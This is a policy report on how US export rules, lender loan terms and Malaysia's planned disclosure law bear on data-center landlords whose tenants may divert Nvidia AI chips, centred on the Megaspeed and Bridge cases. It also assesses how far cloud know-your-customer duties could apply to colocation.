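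None of this proves that a bank asked for the removal. A landlord whose loan depends on its tenants would normally tell its lenders about a change this large, whatever the cause. Bridge may have acted on its own after the bad publicity, or the two companies may have had an ordinary commercial dispute. Hindustan Times reports influence in the opposite direction, with the removal prompting American banks to tighten their loan terms.

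Dina (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* that Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms to a planned loan to Bridge of up to $6.6 billion. The terms would make the landlord responsible for following American chip rules and the Entity List, and would let the banks declare a default if they found a breach. The documents were still drafts in November 2026, and about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had not changed their terms.

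Within weeks, more banks, including Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest, were asking data-center clients who was using their chips and seeking proof of compliance with the new rules, according to NDTV Profit's *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips*. By early December, lenders were increasingly demanding proof of a US export license before releasing money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). The banks face legal risk themselves because the US rule against dealing in unlawfully exported goods also covers financing.

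If a term like the one in Bridge's draft loan makes a landlord answer to its bank for breaches in its halls, a tenant's hidden customer could put the landlord in default. The landlord can protect itself only by passing the same duty on to its tenants, with warranties, audit rights and a right to terminate that match the loan. Lenders may therefore do more than any regulator has so far to get Greenberg Traurig's clauses into new leases. They have much less influence over landlords that don't need to borrow or can borrow from less cautious banks.

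A lender also wants the suspect tenant replaced by a solvent one, preferably before the next loan closes, whereas an investigator wants the machines to stay where they are until someone has counted them.

### How eviction destroys evidence

Nvidia had seen vast quantities of AI servers at Bridge's site in the autumn of 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today. The February letter did not specify what would happen to them. Zenlayer might have bought them or taken over their operation without moving them. Megaspeed might have moved them to another hall in Malaysia, put them in storage or sent them abroad.

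Nine months later, in November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry was still checking whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any of its chips, while the prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. But an unnamed Indonesian official told The Straits Times that most of the hardware probably went to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it then went on to China. Indonesian police who searched premises of Megaspeed's local unit had found racks that looked unused, and no GPUs. Neither government has published a count that would resolve the disagreement.

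A list of serial numbers from the day the servers left Bridge would have helped investigators. According to Știrile ProTV, the ministry never gave Speedmatrix the permit it has needed since July 2025 to export such chips, so if a listed server turned up in China, investigators would have strong evidence that somebody had broken Malaysian law. Without a list, they have to reconstruct the stock from import records and whatever Megaspeed's own census finds.

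Eviction affects some kinds of evidence much more than others:

| Evidence | After an eviction without notice | With notice to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in their racks | The tenant can move, split up or sell them | An inspector counts them and records serial numbers |
| Where they went | The tenant and its carrier know | The tenant names an address, and the next landlord confirms arrival |
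| Records of remote users | The tenant can erase them | A court can order the tenant to keep them |
| Camera footage and entry logs | The landlord deletes them on its usual schedule | The landlord keeps copies |
| Power readings | The landlord probably still has them | Little changes |

A landlord is badly placed to hold the servers back by itself. They belong to the tenant, and a lender may have a claim on them too. Speedmatrix, for example, pledged its computing equipment as collateral to Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary that financed Megaspeed, according to The Business Times. If losing its data center made a tenant like this default on its loan, its lender could claim the machines. In this case the lender belongs to the Chinese group whose access the American rules are meant to limit. (Apex is itself on the Entity List, so it might need a license to take them.)

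A landlord removing a tenant would have to tell the regulator some days before it told the tenant, because a tenant that hears first can start packing that night. A confidentiality clause in the lease could forbid this early notice unless a law or the lease made an exception. The regulator would also need a deadline for its inspection, or the landlord might wait months for an inspector while a new tenant waited for the hall.

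Even when notice works, each extra week lets barred users run more jobs on the chips if the suspicion is correct. A regulator with the legal power could order the landlord to cut the electricity but keep the doors locked, which would stop the computing and leave the machines in place. That would be harsh on an innocent tenant and its customers, so it makes sense only when the evidence is already good. In most cases a few days' warning and an inspector with a list of serial numbers would be enough. DayOne's 90-day exit gives Malaysia time to try this with Speedmatrix, if the servers are still there.

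## What the law already requires of data-center landlords

A landlord can break American export law without buying, selling or shipping an AI chip. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover controlled chips wherever they are, so they apply to a Malaysian company that houses a tenant's Nvidia servers. Most of that company's obligations depend on what it knows about its tenant. Since November 2026, they have also depended on whether a new data-center rule covers landlords as well as the firms that run the chips.

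### Knowing about a violation

General Prohibition Ten of the EAR bars anyone from dealing with a controlled item while knowing that someone has broken the rules, or is about to, in connection with it. The prohibition covers buying and selling, as well as financing, storing, using, transporting, removing and servicing the item. Storing and servicing are the most relevant to a landlord.

Suppose a tenant told its supplier that 1,000 H100s were for its own hall in Johor, but has already agreed to send them to Shenzhen without a license. A landlord that knows this and keeps the crates in its storeroom is fairly clearly storing goods that are part of an intended violation. If the landlord's technicians install the servers and pack them up again a few weeks later, it is also servicing them. The case is harder if the landlord only supplies power and cooling to servers that the tenant installed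 itself. This keeps the chips running, which is a service in the everyday sense, but the landlord could argue that it serviced the room and not the chips.

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, not just certainty. The government can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them, so a landlord can't protect itself by telling its guards not to read shipping labels. But General Prohibition Ten does not require a landlord to look for violations, so a landlord that honestly has no idea who logs on to its tenant's chips does not break this rule by failing to find out.

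Most cases fall between ignorance and certainty. A newspaper allegation that the tenant and the chip manufacturer both deny, as with Megaspeed in 2025, is a reason to ask questions but probably does not amount to awareness of a high probability. If servers sit in sealed crates for months and a request to ship them abroad follows, the landlord is much closer to that standard. Being on the Entity List does not prove a past violation. The United States listed Megaspeed and its affiliates over a "significant risk" of their involvement in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). Still, a landlord that carried on as before after its tenant was listed would struggle to claim later that it had no warning.

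Knowing of a violation also makes eviction riskier for a landlord. General Prohibition Ten covers storing, removing and transporting items, so the landlord could break the rule by keeping the servers or by helping the tenant move them out. Under the EAR, anyone who reports a violation to BIS can ask for permission to go on dealing with the items. A landlord that did this before serving an eviction notice would also give investigators time to count the servers.

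American landlords face an additional restriction. According to BIS's guidance of May 2025, a "U.S. person" may need a license to provide any support or service that could help train an AI model for a company based in China or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The term covers citizens as well as companies, so it includes an American engineer who works for a Singaporean landlord. But the restriction applies only when the person knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A landlord that can't tell training from other work is unlikely to know the model's purpose.

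### The landlord as a witness

The BIS guidance of 13 May 2025, the source of the 10-megawatt threshold for extra scrutiny, advises companies that supply chips to get a written attestation from the receiving data center. The attestation should affirm that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the site has the infrastructure to run the type of server being supplied. BIS also recommends that suppliers visit the site or hire an independent auditor to confirm this.

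The data center therefore provides evidence for someone else's compliance check. A landlord breaks no rule by declining to answer, but the guidance counts it as a red flag if a data center cannot or will not affirm that it has enough power, cooling and space. Suppliers are supposed to resolve red flags before shipping, so if a landlord doesn't answer, its tenant could lose the chips, and the landlord could perhaps lose the tenant.

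Landlords are well placed to confirm both points, because the lease establishes that the tenant may operate at the site, and the landlord designed or at least approved the circuits and cooling. An attestation also directly addresses false leases like those in the Supermicro case. The guidance came out while the alleged shipments to China in that case were under way. An attestation would have helped only if the supplier had contacted the landlord directly, because anyone who can forge a lease can also forge an attestation.

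The attestation covers only the type of server, not the number, so a landlord with one suitable rack could answer truthfully even if its tenant had ordered 2,000 servers. The supplier would have to ask separately how many kilowatts the tenant has reserved.

BIS directs questions about remote users to the tenant. If the buyer is an IaaS provider, the guidance suggests getting the provider's own attestation that it is not giving companies from China or other embargoed countries access to the chips for AI training. This division of labour is sensible because the landlord can vouch for the building but not for the tenant's users.

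One of the guidance's red flags fits colocation poorly. BIS tells suppliers to be wary of a customer that is "co-located with", or has a similar address to, a company on a U.S. blacklist. A shared address may well indicate a shared owner in a small office building, but dozens of unrelated tenants can have the same street address in a retail data center. If one of them is added to the Entity List, the red flag applies to all the others. A landlord could clear most of them quickly by confirming that they rent separate cages under separate contracts.

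### Section 744.24

The interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on 19 November 2026. It adds section 744.24 to the EAR, which requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP (about 758 H100s) to restricted companies. This report uses "restricted companies" to mean companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a U.S. arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counts 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

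The rule covers only chips located abroad, so it would not require a license for a Chinese company to rent the same number of H100s in Virginia. It makes no exception for foreign data centers that American companies operate, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The license requirement covers computing provided "to or for" a restricted company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS intends this to include computing provided to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. For example, a Singaporean developer might rent chips from a neocloud in Johor, train a model on them and supply it to a company in Shanghai. The Shanghai company would never log on to the chips and would be three contracts away from the landlord.

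A license can also become necessary after the chips arrive. Suppose a neocloud with 1,000 H100s in a rented hall lets a Chinese company use 700 of them. That is about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit of 12 million. Assigning the customer another 60 chips would take the total over the limit. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer within the country that requires authorisation, even though no machine has moved. The neocloud can make the change with a few commands in its scheduler. If the 60 chips were already busy with another customer's work, the landlord's meter would show no change.

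The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship chips without a license must notify the recipient that any later restricted use would need BIS authorisation. If the tenant buys the chips, the notice goes to the tenant, and the landlord may never see it unless the lease requires the tenant to pass it on.

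BIS adds up the computing that restricted companies receive at one data center or across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A tenant therefore can't avoid the limit by putting 400 H100s with each of two landlords and running them as one cluster. Neither landlord would know the total, though heavy network traffic between the sites might make one of them suspicious.

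In a shared building, the same calculation also depends on what "data center" means. Suppose two unrelated neoclouds rent halls from one landlord, and each provides 400 H100s to Chinese customers. Each supplies about 6.3 million TPP, just over half the limit. If "data center" means the building, their combined 12.7 million TPP exceeds the limit, even though neither firm knows about the other's customers and the landlord knows about none of them. If it means each firm's own cluster, both are under the limit. The second reading is far more workable. The idea of linked data centers also supports it, since it depends on whether machines work together, not on who owns the building. But a cautious supplier might still ask about the whole building.

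The rule has an exception for data centers that provide computing only for a "commercial recommender system", which is software that ranks or suggests products, services or content, such as the feed in a shopping or video app. The system must be used exclusively for this purpose and cannot generate new content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exception could matter a great deal for Malaysia, since The Straits Times reports that data centers there also host social media and e-commerce applications, so not all their Chinese business is at risk. A landlord can't check whether a tenant qualifies, because one night of model training on the same chips would make the use non-exclusive, and only an unusually fast meter would detect it.

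It is unclear how long the exception lasts. Katten found that, under the rule's preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a license, which contradicts the exception in the rule itself. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

### When a data center cannot name its customers

The rule's most immediate effect on landlords may come through their tenants' suppliers. According to Holland & Knight, suppliers must obtain information about the foreign data center's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, the supplier is presumed to know that the chips are for a restricted use. National Law Review describes the missing information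 as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before proceeding. Katten treats the presumption as one the supplier can overcome by resolving the red flag.

An honest landlord would often fail this test if a supplier treated it as "the data center". Its customer is the tenant, and it can probably identify the tenant's owners. But if the tenant is a neocloud, the landlord has to answer that it doesn't know who the neocloud's customers are. That inability to provide information triggers the presumption just as a refusal would.

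The supplier would presumably put the question to the neocloud, which is buying the chips and has the customer records. The landlord could still help confirm the address, the lease and the contracted power. But some suppliers may ask everyone involved, to avoid liability. Landlords could then end up demanding lists of remote users from their tenants, even though no law directly requires them to.

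Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to find out about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to the information. A landlord whose tenant is a neocloud is one contract further removed from those customers, so its lease would have to require the tenant to collect the information and share it.

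### Chips already in the building

Data centers that were already providing more than the limit to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Morrison Foerster quotes the rule as saying that those without one will "face future export restrictions", which sounds more like a threat to their supply of new chips than a penalty for a violation. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days, and tells companies to work out who is responsible for licensing.

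For a colocated cluster, the tenant is the obvious license applicant, because it has the contract with the restricted company and knows how many chips that company uses. A landlord applying alone could supply little more than an address and a power reading. The landlord should still ask to see the tenant's license or application before the deadline, because a tenant that loses a large Chinese customer may be unable to pay its rent.

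BIS also claims that some of these arrangements were illegal before the new rule. A control from October 2023 requires a license to export advanced chips to any country "for an entity" with headquarters or a parent in China. BIS now says the requirement has always covered cases where the Chinese company was the indirect purchaser of the chips, or used more than half of a data center's computing remotely. It encourages companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

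National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as discovering a prohibition that had supposedly existed for years. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention remote computing, and companies built data centers across Southeast Asia believing that renting chips to Chinese customers was legal. Nvidia, at least, seems to have been careful about the proportion of Chinese customers. It told cloud partners to keep them to 49 percent of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

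The claim matters to landlords because General Prohibition Ten bars them from knowingly storing or servicing illegally exported chips. If BIS is right, a hall that has mainly served one Chinese company since 2024 may contain such chips. A landlord that discovers Alibaba is behind a tenant now has to ask whether Alibaba uses more than half the computing or indirectly bought the chips. The tenant can answer, but a yes could cause trouble for both the tenant and the landlord.

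The rule also makes it harder for a landlord to get rid of a tenant's chips. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their use. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with different exceptions. If a Malaysian landlord seized 1,000 H100s from a tenant that had stopped paying rent and sold them to a local company, the landlord would be making a transfer and would need an American license. A sale to a company headquartered in the United States would be exempt, as long as the seller filed the required monthly reports.

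### Does the landlord possess the chips or provide the computing?

Whether section 744.24 applies to a landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling depends on whether housing a tenant's servers counts as possessing them, and on whether supplying a building and electricity to a firm that rents out computing counts as providing the computing. WilmerHale's reading, the broadest, extends the license requirement to whoever is "in possession of, or responsible for" the hardware, so a data center operator could need a license for chips that somebody else imported.

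Other law firms describe the same provision differently. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), for example, describes it as a control for "operators of advanced chips" at foreign data centers.

| Source | Whom the rule covers | Would a pure landlord fit? |
|---|---|---|
| WilmerHale | Anyone in possession of, or responsible for, the hardware | Perhaps, if housing a server counts as possession |
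| Morrison Foerster | After a change of use, the person possessing the item, even if it took no part in the original sale | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| National Law Review | After a change of use, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer | Only if it runs the chips or makes the transfer |
| Katten | After a change of use, the current owner, even if it took no part in the original shipment | Probably not |
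| Milbank | Operators of advanced chips that provide computing to restricted companies | No |

These are short summaries for clients, so small differences in wording may not reflect deliberate disagreements. The differences still matter because a landlord could be covered by the rule under WilmerHale's wording but not under Milbank's.

The case for including landlords rests mostly on possession. A landlord that receives crates at its loading dock and locks them in its own storeroom has custody of the chips in any ordinary sense. It can more plausibly deny possession once the tenant installs the chips in a private cage, and more plausibly still in a wholesale hall where the tenant controls the doors. A landlord of a powered shell may have no access to the chips at all. If possession were the test, a landlord's duties would therefore depend on who controlled access to the chips, and it could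 avoid those duties by giving up the control that makes it useful to an investigator.

BIS's May 2025 guidance gives the broad reading some support, because it lists "data center providers" as an example of IaaS providers. But its passage on attestations treats the data center and the end user as separate parties, which makes sense only if the data center can belong to someone other than the end user. The guidance is therefore weak evidence for either side.

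The case against requiring the landlord to get a license is stronger, because possession alone does not trigger the license requirement. Someone also has to export, re-export or transfer the chips. When a neocloud gives a Chinese customer more computing, the neocloud decides on the change, makes it and bills for it without the landlord's involvement. The landlord doesn't provide access to computing either, and it charges by the kilowatt regardless of what the chips are used for. The most natural reading of the law firms' descriptions is that the tenant needs the license, while the landlord faces liability mainly under General Prohibition Ten, once it knows the tenant doesn't have one.

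YTL Power, the Malaysian landlord whose Johor site reportedly held chips that Speedmatrix ran for Alibaba, said the rule did not affect its colocation services, according to The Business Times. YTL has an interest in that conclusion and BIS has not endorsed it, but it is consistent with the distinction between housing chips and operating them.

Many landlords are not pure landlords, however. If one also sells cloud services, section 744.24 covers that part of its business. A landlord that shares in a tenant's revenue, or runs the tenant's cluster on contract, would find it hard to deny that it is an operator or is "responsible for" the hardware. Katten directs its advice to companies that own, operate or finance data centers, and recommends many of the lease terms that Greenberg Traurig had proposed. It also advises them to keep a running total of the computing that each group of related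 customers receives. A pure landlord couldn't do this without data from its tenants.

A law can cover landlords explicitly, as Norway's data-center rules do. They define a data-center service as one that enables customers to install, connect and operate computing equipment, including physical security, power and cooling. A colocation provider that charges for this is an operator, according to The Legal 500's *Building For Compliance, Not Just For Capacity* (2026), and operators must register with the Norwegian Communications Authority before they start work. A landlord counts as an operator at any size, while a firm that runs a data center only for itself counts only above half a megawatt of contracted electrical capacity. Norway's rules are meant for security and preparedness, so they are not a model for export controls, but BIS could remove most of the uncertainty with a similar definition.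 It is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### Whether BIS had the authority

The objection that BIS exceeded its powers starts from BIS's own past advice. According to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity to a customer was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. It reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user, who receives only the results of the computation.

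BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would expand the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, to cover access to controlled technology through cloud services. WilmerHale points out that BIS seems to have believed it needed the bill to regulate remote access. The bill has had some support from both parties but had not become law by 18 November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

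The rule's origin is also unusual. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. A challenger would surely mention the rule's origin, though it does not make the rule unlawful.

BIS has a reasonable case for requiring a license for new chips when the data center will serve Chinese companies. The statute clearly lets it control chip shipments, and it has long attached conditions like this one about how a buyer will use them. Its position on chips already in place is more doubtful. The EAR define a transfer within a country as a change in the end use or end user, and BIS says that a data center that starts serving restricted companies has changed the end use. A court might accept that, or it might decide that BIS is trying to regulate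 a service by calling it a transfer of goods. The 90-day licensing requirement looks weakest because it can apply to data centers that have had no new shipment or change.

A foreign landlord would be unwise to rely on these doubts. The 2018 statute exempts BIS's decisions from most of the court review that applies to other federal rules, so a legal challenge would be difficult and slow. BIS also warned in its May 2025 guidance that it may put foreign companies on the Entity List for conduct against American national security interests "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". A listing could do more damage than a fine to a landlord that depends on American equipment and banks.

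### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia announced the other new requirement on 12 November 2026, when its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know where each data center is, who operates it and which large cloud companies are behind it, according to The Vanguard USA, citing the national news agency Bernama. Malaysia has approved 117 data-center projects, of which 55 are operating. The 117 projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times. The average is about 200 megawatts per project, twenty times the level at which BIS advises suppliers to look more closely.

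The disclosure duty is not yet law. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), which covers the same announcement, reports that the government was considering legislation. Later in November, the Digital Ministry expected to bring a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill to Parliament in 2027 if the government approved it, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Johari said the trade ministry was already gathering customer information but did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. He also narrowed the plan to GPUs subject to American export controls.

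Johari had colocation in mind. He said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. A duty on data centers to report imports could easily miss these GPUs, because the tenant is usually the importer. If "data center" means the landlord, it could truthfully report no imports while its halls held thousands of GPUs. The law would need to require tenants to report their imports or landlords to collect the numbers from them. It would also need to require figures for each tenant, not just the whole site, because the site's total would hide a mismatch between one tenant's chips and its power use.

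Landlords may struggle to comply without a law that overrides their contracts. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that colocation operators may not know much about who ultimately uses the computing. He suggested starting with a secure, confidential reporting channel, so that the government could identify the sites that matter without exposing business secrets.

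Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that Johari's announcement also did not specify whether operators would have to disclose chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect sites. Without serial numbers, a tenant could report 1,000 GPUs, sell them and put other machines in their place.

Under the same plan, Malaysia intends to bill data centers for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use, which might make landlords more watchful. A site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 would pay for all 100. If a tenant kept its servers in crates or had quietly shipped them abroad, the landlord would receive a bill for the unused capacity. The landlord would probably pass the cost on to the tenant under the lease, but it would have a reason to ask why the hall was drawing so little power.

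## Which cloud know-your-customer duties could apply to colocation

None of the American or Malaysian rules described so far directly requires a landlord to verify who its tenant is. In January 2024, the U.S. Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, but it never finalised the rule. Some of the draft would suit a landlord with little change, but not the parts about what customers do on the machines, because only the tenant has those records.

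### The January 2024 proposal

The draft began as a measure against foreign hackers, who were renting American servers for theft and espionage and quickly moving to replacements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make American IaaS providers verify their foreign customers. The department asked for comments that September and received 21. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added reports on foreign customers that train large AI models, and identity checks by foreign companies that resell American cloud services. The department published the combined draft on 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April.

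Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That removed the instruction behind the training reports but left in place the 2021 order, which is the basis for identity checks. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, still described the rule as proposed but not enacted when AGORA collected the text in March 2025. Shah and Feldman more recently judged the effort effectively dead.

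The draft would have required each provider to have a written Customer Identification Program. Before opening an account, the provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address and telephone number. It would also log the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account, with the date and time of each access. It would collect the same information about beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25 percent of the customer or exercise "substantial control" over it. The provider would keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. If the customer and all its owners turned out to be American, the other duties would not apply.

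Foreign resellers would need their own programs, and the American provider would be responsible for them. If the department asked for a reseller's program, the provider would have ten days to supply it. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The department could also ban or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or for people in a whole country. A provider would have to report any transaction that it knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The department left the technical definition of such a model for later.

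Only American companies counted as providers, which excluded their foreign subsidiaries. A foreign company had duties only if it resold an American provider's service, so Speedmatrix, the Malaysian firm that ran its own chips, would have had none. If the department kept this limit in a version for landlords, it also would not cover YTL Power and most of the other landlords in the Megaspeed affair.

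### Is colocation an IaaS product?

The draft defines an IaaS product as one that provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the customer "deploy and run software that is not predefined". Under this definition, the customer "typically does not manage or control most of the underlying hardware". It expressly covers dedicated servers.

Ordinary colocation doesn't fit this definition well. The firm with 1,000 H100s in a rented hall can run any software it likes, but its own servers provide the processing and storage. It pays the landlord for space, electricity and cooling. The firm also manages its own hardware. The word "typically" in the definition means that this last point isn't decisive by itself, but the Bureau of Industry and Security explained the definition as covering services in which the customer "does not manage or control the underlying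 hardware" and pays someone else for access to it.

The draft's exclusion of domain name registrars supports the same reading. It excludes them because they give the customer no processing, storage, network or other computing resource. A landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling could make the same argument.

The two arguments for including landlords are fairly weak. The first is that many landlords sell internet access, and "networks" are on the definition's list of resources. But a network port doesn't give the tenant a machine on which to run software. The second is that the definition covers "unmanaged" products, for which the provider only has to keep the product available, and that is roughly what a landlord does. But an unmanaged IaaS product is still a computer that belongs to the provider.

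The department might have applied the definition to colocation anyway. It called the definition "expansive" and said it included content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body whose members include cloud providers and data centers, objected that customers of such networks can't run their own software on them. If the coalition was right, the department was already reading the definition more broadly than its words allow.

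The draft treats landlords differently if they also rent out equipment. INCOMPAS (2024), a communications trade association, told another part of the Commerce Department that colocation customers can rent "equipment, space, and bandwidth" from a data center's owner. Rented servers are IaaS under the draft, even if they are in a rack next to a tenant's own servers. A landlord that rented out both servers and space would therefore have had to verify the foreign customers who rented its servers, but not a tenant that kept 1,000 of its own H100s in the same data center.

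Trade associations mostly argued about how to separate infrastructure from software. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted the department to exclude services that provide finished applications or tools for building them. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition warned that the definition could include every blogging platform. It also pointed out that the department used a low estimate of 25 affected providers in one place and started from about 1,800 companies in another. It added that the census category that best matched the definition had more than 17,000 companies. That category covers firms that provide infrastructure for hosting, so it could include many landlords.

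Colocation firms seem to have said little publicly about whether the definition included them. The closest evidence of their view is a joint letter published by the technology trade association CCIA (2024). Its signatories included the Information Technology Industry Council, which has had the colocation companies Equinix and Digital Realty as members, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Industry Pushes Back On SEC's 'Unworkable' Green Disclosure Rules*. The signatories wrote that providers lack ready access to information about how their customers train AI. Landlords have even less access, but the letter doesn't establish how Equinix or Digital Realty read the definition.

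### Egan and Heim's scheme

The draft would have applied to foreign customers of any size, including those on free trials. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) had proposed a scheme for very large customers only. They borrowed the idea from banking and aimed to identify the developers of the most capable AI models, whether foreign or domestic.

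A customer would come under the scheme when its total computing passed a threshold. Providers bill by the chip-hour, which they can convert:

**operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved**

For example, a provider that rents out 1,000 H100s for 30 days bills for 720,000 chip-hours. Each H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the customer performed at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. The provider may not know how close the chips came to full speed, but it can calculate this upper limit by assuming they ran at full speed.

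Once a customer passed the threshold, the provider would verify its identity, look for signs of fraud and keep records. It would report customers that matched "high-risk" profiles written by the government. A profile might describe a new company with no known business that suddenly buys as much computing as a leading AI developer. The government could then require the provider to deny the customer access. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, partly because American cloud and chip companies could lose market share.

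They wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly, since developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Providers would also have to cooperate so that a customer couldn't stay under the threshold by splitting its work among several of them.

Egan and Heim leave colocated chips as an open question. Their "compute providers" are mainly cloud companies, but they suggest that the scheme could later include companies that use large numbers of their own chips, which would monitor their own computing and keep records. They say this needs more research, and they don't discuss whether anyone outside the company would check the records.

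### Duty by duty

The table takes the duties in the 2024 draft and in Egan and Heim's scheme, and gives the version a landlord could perform.

| Duty on a cloud provider | Landlord's version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer | Verify the company that signs the lease and any other company that occupies the space | Carries over |
| Identify beneficial owners | The same, plus the ultimate parent and its headquarters | Carries over |
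| Keep records | Keep identity papers, the lease, delivery and removal logs, and power readings | Carries over |
| Apply extra checks above a computing threshold | Use the tenant's declared chips, or its contracted power | Carries over only if replaced |
| Report high-risk customers | Use profiles based on ownership, deliveries and power | Carries over only if replaced |
| Suspend access | Cut power to racks or a hall | Carries over only if replaced |
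| Log users' internet addresses | None | Does not carry over, unless the tenant keeps the log |
| Check remote users and resellers' customers | Confirm that the tenant has a program for checking them | Does not carry over, unless the tenant does the checks |
| Report large training runs | Pass on the tenant's report | Does not carry over, unless the tenant writes the report |

Verifying a customer should be easier for a landlord than for a cloud provider. The draft was written for customers who could open an account in minutes and abandon it the same day. A tenant with 125 servers has to sign a lease, arrange freight and send engineers with identification. Landlords also have far fewer customers, especially in wholesale colocation.

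Landlords should ask for the name and headquarters of a customer's ultimate parent as well as its individual owners, because the 25 percent rule covers only individuals. If five people each own a fifth of a company, none reaches 25 percent, and the landlord has to judge whether any of them has substantial control. A subsidiary of a large listed group may also have no individual owner at that level. Asking Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, only about individuals might produce no useful answer, while asking about its ultimate parent would immediately show that the parent is headquartered in China. The individual test is more useful for a company like MSFusion, whose only shareholder is a Cayman Islands holding company.

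The draft's two-year record-keeping period would start when the last of the tenant's servers left. A landlord can easily keep entry logs and half-hourly power readings that long. Video is harder to keep because the files are large, so a rule could require the landlord to save only footage of large deliveries and removals.

A landlord can't apply Egan and Heim's threshold because it has no chip-hour figures to convert, but a chip count is a workable replacement. The tenant declares the model and number of its chips, and anyone can then calculate their combined total processing performance (TPP), the unit in which BIS set its 2026 limit. This measures the tenant's computing capacity, not how much of it the tenant used.

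Contracted power is too crude for that calculation, but it is useful for deciding which tenants have to declare their chips. A threshold of 1 megawatt would miss small clusters of the newest chips. A second threshold of 50 kilowatts per rack would include them without covering every company with a room of ordinary servers.

The case for making landlords report training runs is weak, because they have neither the job scheduler nor the usage billing data, and it is disputed whether even cloud providers can do it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says that IaaS providers cannot monitor customers' workloads and would have to rely on what customers told them. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably recognise large jobs from billing and technical data. The coalition was arguing against the rule on behalf of mostly small and medium-sized firms, and a large AI cloud with its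 own scheduler can surely do better than a small web host.

Even if the tenant writes the report, it is useful for the landlord to pass it on, because the landlord will notice if no report arrives. The landlord should not have to vouch for the contents, because it would then either demand its tenants' customer lists to protect itself or sign statements it couldn't check. A sealed report, or a receipt showing that the tenant had filed directly with the regulator, would avoid both problems.

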